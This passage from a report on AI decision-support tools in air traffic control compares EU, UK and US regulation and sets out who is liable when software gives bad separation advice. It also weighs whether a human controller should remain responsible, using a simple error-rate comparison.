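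Software that only advises controllers has to meet the fewest regulatory requirements. In the EU, an air navigation service provider has to assess the safety of any change to its system, notify its regulator, and wait for approval if the regulator decides to review the change. Since 2023, EU rules have also required EASA to certify the design of equipment that supports separation, with transitional arrangements for existing systems. The provider has to train its controllers to use the tool, but their legal responsibility stays the same.

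A tool that acts under supervision would go through the same process but need more evidence. The provider would have to show that the software gives safe clearances and that controllers can notice a bad one and correct it in time. The second is probably harder to show, since controllers in a Maastricht experiment paid less attention to the flights they had delegated.

Before a tool could act alone, its software would need approval, and lawmakers would have to decide who takes over the duties that a licensed controller has now. They could make the provider directly responsible for the flights the software handles, and require a named manager to stop the service if it becomes unsafe.

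In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) oversees changes at NATS under similar rules. The CAA published general principles for AI in 2024, including one on accountability, but as of 2026 it does not seem to have set out how a provider could get approval for software that separates aircraft without a controller.

The American process is less independent than Europe's, because the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control. A separate office within the agency oversees the air traffic service and must approve certain changes, such as new separation minima. But the same administrator is ultimately in charge of both the office and the service, and has promoted SMART in public. That makes an outside audit more useful than it would be in Europe, even for a tool that only advises.

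### Who answers for bad advice?

Suppose a program proposes a right turn that resolves one conflict but causes another, because it has the wrong level for a third aircraft. The controller accepts, and two aircraft collide. A court would usually ask what a reasonably competent controller would have done with the same information and time. If the radar display showed the correct level and the controller had a minute to check, the controller may have been negligent. If the display showed the same wrong level, the fault lies more with the provider or the supplier.

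Passengers' families would probably claim from the airlines first. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline has to pay proven damages of up to about $200,000 per passenger whoever was at fault, and it often has to pay more. It can then try to recover the money from the air navigation service provider, which may claim from the software's supplier. Controllers rarely pay such damages, but they can lose their jobs or face prosecution.

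Controllers also risk blame for rejecting good advice. If a controller turns down a safe proposal and chooses another solution that leads to a loss of separation, the system's records will include the safe proposal, and the decision will look much worse than it did at the time. The controller also can't blame the software, as they could have if they had followed bad advice. Controllers who understand this may accept advice they doubt, which defeats the purpose of asking them to review it.

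A provider can reduce this pressure by judging both decisions the same way, on whether the controller acted reasonably given what was known at the time. EU incident-reporting rules already promote a "just culture", in which employers do not punish staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but they do not bind prosecutors in the same way.

In its legal analysis for ARGOS, EUROCONTROL expects liability to move from operators, such as controllers, towards organisations and producers. This is reasonable because a person who no longer chooses the clearance has less opportunity to be negligent, while the provider still chooses which flights to give to the software and the producer decides how the software behaves.

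A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An air traffic control provider that develops its own software could count as the manufacturer.

Liability had already moved towards organisations in the Überlingen case, which involved no AI. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable for errors by Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, because separating aircraft in German airspace was the state's task and no valid agreement delegated it. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, most of them managers, of negligent homicide. The controller was not on trial, because a man whose family had died in the collision had killed him in 2004.

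American law may not shift liability to organisations and producers as readily. The federal government pays for negligence by the controllers it employs and generally shields them from personal claims, but it is not liable for its policy choices. A court might therefore hear a claim that a controller carelessly followed bad advice, but dismiss a claim that the FAA chose a poor tool. The supplier may also have a defence if it built the software to the government's precise specifications, although American courts disagree about whether this defence applies outside military equipment. The controller's conduct could then be the easiest thing to sue over, even if the software was the main cause.

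### Should a person have to decide?

The usual case for a human decision-maker rests partly on accountability. A controller can explain a decision to investigators and lose a licence over it, while a program can be corrected but not held responsible. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations has long held that controllers must remain the key element of the system, use automation actively, and have clearly defined legal responsibilities. Most of the controllers interviewed for AWARE wanted software that only advises, for much the same reason.

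Unusual events are the other reason, and perhaps the better one, to keep human controllers in charge. On 11 September 2001 American controllers helped to land some 4,500 aircraft within a few hours, after an order that nobody had rehearsed on that scale. A program might have resolved the conflicts faster, but its designers would have had to foresee the situation, or at least give the program enough freedom to handle it.

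The argument against keeping controllers legally responsible is that people cannot properly check decisions that come too quickly, as in NASA's busiest runs. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Keeping a controller legally responsible in such conditions protects the organisation more than the passengers.

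Human approval can even make good software less safe. Let e be the share of its advice that is unsafe, c the share of unsafe advice that controllers catch, and w the share of safe advice that they replace with something unsafe. Approval prevents more errors than it causes if:

ec > (1 − e)w

Suppose, hypothetically, that controllers catch half of the unsafe proposals and introduce an error into one safe proposal in 1,000. If 1 percent of proposals are unsafe, controller approval prevents about five errors for each one it causes. If only one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe, controller approval causes about 20 errors for each one it prevents.

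This argument would justify removing the controller only if a provider knew e accurately, including for emergencies, equipment failures and weather new to the software. No developer of conflict-resolution software seems to have published such evidence. Controllers' own error rate also matters less if a conflict probe checks their alternatives before they use them. So the case for human approval is still good at present traffic levels, where a controller usually has time to think.

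Providers and regulators have mostly taken this position, while leaving room to change it. NATS wants Project Bluebird's agents to advise, and Maastricht plans to keep ARGOS under supervision until its later stages. EASA has described level 3 but has not yet said how anyone could reach it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, written mainly for aircraft, treats AI as a tool and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it.
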